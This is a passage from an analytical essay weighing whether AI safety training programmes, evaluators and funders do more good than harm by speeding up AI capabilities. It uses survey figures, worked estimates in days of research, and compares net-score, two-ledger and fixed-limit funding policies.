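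The comparison depends heavily on safety jobs inside AI companies. In the 2024 survey, people on labs' safety teams generally chose "alignment/control", and some also chose capabilities. The categories overlap even more in a 2025 MATS survey of 106 respondents. About 95% were at an AI safety organization and 81% were at a frontier lab, so at least three-quarters were in both groups. The respondents were also unusually engaged and successful alumni. Neither survey can show how many people are making a lab's models safer and how many are making them easier to sell.

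Suppose there are 80 alumni in safety and 10 in capabilities. If a quarter of the safety group mainly help companies launch products sooner, and a critic counts them as capabilities staff, the ratio falls from 8:1 to 2:1.

With eight safety hires for every capabilities hire, the placements are net negative only if one capabilities hire does more than eight times as much harm as one safety hire does good. The same MATS commenter guessed that one new median safety researcher makes up for about 100 new median capabilities researchers, though they also considered ten a reasonable estimate. In a 2023 defence of its programme, MATS had put the number at five to ten, because safety has more easy improvements left and most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation". MATS has an obvious interest in a high estimate, and nobody has measured the actual ratio.

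A figure like 100 might come from an estimate like Linch's in 2022, which compared 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 30,000 people working on capabilities. An average alignment researcher does 1/300 of a year's safety work, or about 29 hours of the field's time. An average capabilities researcher brings AI forward by at most 1/30,000 of a year, or about 18 minutes. Linch used the estimate to argue against Larsen and colleagues, since an average person would need to be 100 times better at delaying AI than at safety research for the switch to be worthwhile, but it also supports MATS.

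But the people on Anthropic's pretraining team are not average capabilities researchers. Suppose that progress at the frontier depends on 10,000 people and that 2,000 work on safety. One average safety hire then offsets five average capabilities hires. To offset eight safety hires, a capabilities hire would have to be 40 times as influential as the average person at the frontier. A typical graduate of a training programme isn't that influential, though a few founders and inventors are. If most of the safety jobs really involve safety work, MATS's placements have probably done more good than harm by this measure.

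The comparison should also leave out people who would have had the same jobs anyway. MATS argued in 2023 that most of its scholars would have gone into AI regardless, because the median scholar was a graduate student in a technical subject. That makes MATS less responsible for alumni who joined capabilities teams, and for some of those in safety. In the 2024 survey, 78% said that one of their publications possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS, which is some evidence that the program changed what people produced.

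Even a good average can hide one very harmful result. In the November 2025 post *AI safety undervalues founders*, a leader of MATS argued for starting many more safety organizations. In the comments, he compared about 150 organizations that promote safety with two startups, Mechanize and Calaveras, that came out of the field and sell training data or environments. A critic thought the central examples of founders in AI safety were the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. Including those three companies raises the number of harmful organizations only from two to five, but it could change the total from net benefit to net harm.

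### When the harm is a bad decision

The same critic complained that labs put great pressure on their safety staff to understate the difficulty of alignment and the risks from AI. That would be a legitimacy harm, which is hard to measure in days because it doesn't necessarily change when AI arrives. It does damage when it leads someone to make a worse decision, so the expected harm is the increase in the probability of that decision multiplied by the damage the decision would do.

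For example, suppose a legislature is considering a testing requirement that would do as much for safety as six months of the field's work. If an evaluator's involvement with a lab makes legislators one percentage point more likely to drop it, the expected harm is

0.01 × 182 = 1.8 days.

An evaluator with 20 average researchers would become net negative at four percentage points. Both numbers in this calculation are guesses, and critics of METR and Apollo haven't identified a decision to base them on. The harm may also be impossible to express in months of research, because if a reassured executive releases a model that kills everyone, nobody will be left to do research. For decisions of that kind, the change in the probability of catastrophe is a better measure than time.

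An evaluator's work can also lead to better decisions. Larsen and colleagues were excited in 2022 about the tests that Beth Barnes and her team, the future METR, were developing. They hoped an alarming result would persuade a lab to delay, and ideally several labs to slow down for years. A 1% chance of a one-year delay is an expected delay of 3.7 days, about twice the harm in the example. Anthropic paused within a month of METR's finding about its pace of research, which makes that hope seem less far-fetched than it did when labs were launching on schedule after every evaluation.

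### What funders say they do

The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals and small projects, gave Hobbhahn a grant for safety research before he started Apollo. After FTX's collapse, one of its grantmakers, speaking personally, said donors could not be sure that the fund did good, and doubted that anyone could find projects with more than a 60% or 70% chance of being net positive for the long-term future. Those odds are better than Karnofsky's 51 to 49, but they still leave a substantial chance of harm.

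According to the grantmaker, the fund's managers think about capability spillovers and take each other's warnings seriously. They also tend to be more optimistic than many forum users about aligning today's kinds of models, which the grantmaker expects to have more spillovers than most approaches. Some grantees go on to work at Anthropic or DeepMind. The grantmaker thought safety work there was good, but opposed taking other jobs at the big labs.

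The fund publishes its grants, so outsiders can judge them, but it hadn't kept good track of the harm they did. The grantmaker could not have listed the fund's ten worst grants with an estimate of the damage from each, though the fund was working on this. The fund had some firm limits, and had turned down a few grants for legal or public relations reasons even though the grantmaker liked them. But those limits concerned risks to the fund more than the risk of speeding up AI.

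Coefficient Giving's field-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. It has made a serious effort to measure benefits, including surveys of people's careers in 2020 and 2023, but its account of harm is much less detailed. Asya Bergal, who works on the team, says she thinks the good outweighs the bad based on an overall assessment of the field's work, but she doesn't set out that assessment. She also expects the field's future effect on the pace of AI to be much smaller than any past effect, because so much money and interest now come from people unconnected with the safety movement. That is a good reason to worry less about adding one more engineer to AI development, but a grant could still help produce another AI company like Anthropic.

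Funders can also limit risk by keeping organizations small. *AI safety undervalues founders* complains that grantmakers have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of new groups, and that a 2022 memo discouraged mass recruitment for fear of lowering the field's quality. Frontier labs meanwhile doubled or tripled in size each year. The critic in the comments replied that people who don't get the resources they expect from a growing field start trying to weaken its standards. Caution about growth has drawbacks as well as benefits, and neither side estimated the size of either.

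### One score, two ledgers or a limit

A funder with all these estimates still has to decide how to use them. The table compares two invented organizations, and its last column shows what happens if the true acceleration is between half and twice the estimate.

| Organization | Research | Acceleration | Net score | Range of net scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small theory group | 10 days | 3 days | +7 | +4 to +8.5 |
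| Group working with a lab | 60 days | 50 days | +10 | −40 to +35 |

A funder who uses a single net score will choose the group working with a lab. This is the only one of the three policies that always gives an answer, and it works well for similar projects with modest risks. But it can give a safe project and a dangerous one the same score. A forum user building a model of safety careers proposed a 90% chance that doubling the field's staff reduces AI risk by 10%, and a 10% chance that it increases the risk by 10%. The average is an 8% reduction, the same as for a certain 8% reduction. A critic advised people to work out why past safety research did harm before adjusting such numbers. A participant in the April 2026 discussion remarked that even people who agree that some safety work is net negative disagree about whose work that is.

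With separate ledgers for benefit and harm, the funder would see that the second group's result depends on subtracting two large and uncertain numbers. Readers could apply their own values, so someone who thinks late time is precious could multiply the acceleration by four without reworking the research estimate. Donors would also see how little funders know. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, would have needed its missing list of bad grants to fill in the harm ledger. The drawback is that separate ledgers don't determine what a funder should do, and a funder who likes a project can always decide that the benefits matter more.

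A fixed limit prevents that. A funder might refuse any project with more than a 1% chance of bringing AI forward by six months, whatever its expected benefits. At 1%, the expected loss is 1.8 days, so a funder using a single score would approve many of the projects just above the limit. The argument for refusing them is that people are bad at estimating small probabilities, especially for projects they want to fund. If the true chance is 5%, the expected loss is nine days, more than the 20 researchers in the first example produce in a year.

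Such a limit makes the most sense for irreversible acts, such as publishing a powerful model's weights or helping to start a lab. For ordinary research it would mostly add paperwork, and it might prevent the collaborations with labs that are most likely to produce work that gets used. It would have required Open Philanthropy to estimate in 2017 how much its grant might speed up OpenAI, but it wouldn't have stopped Yudkowsky from introducing Hassabis to Thiel, which didn't require a grant.
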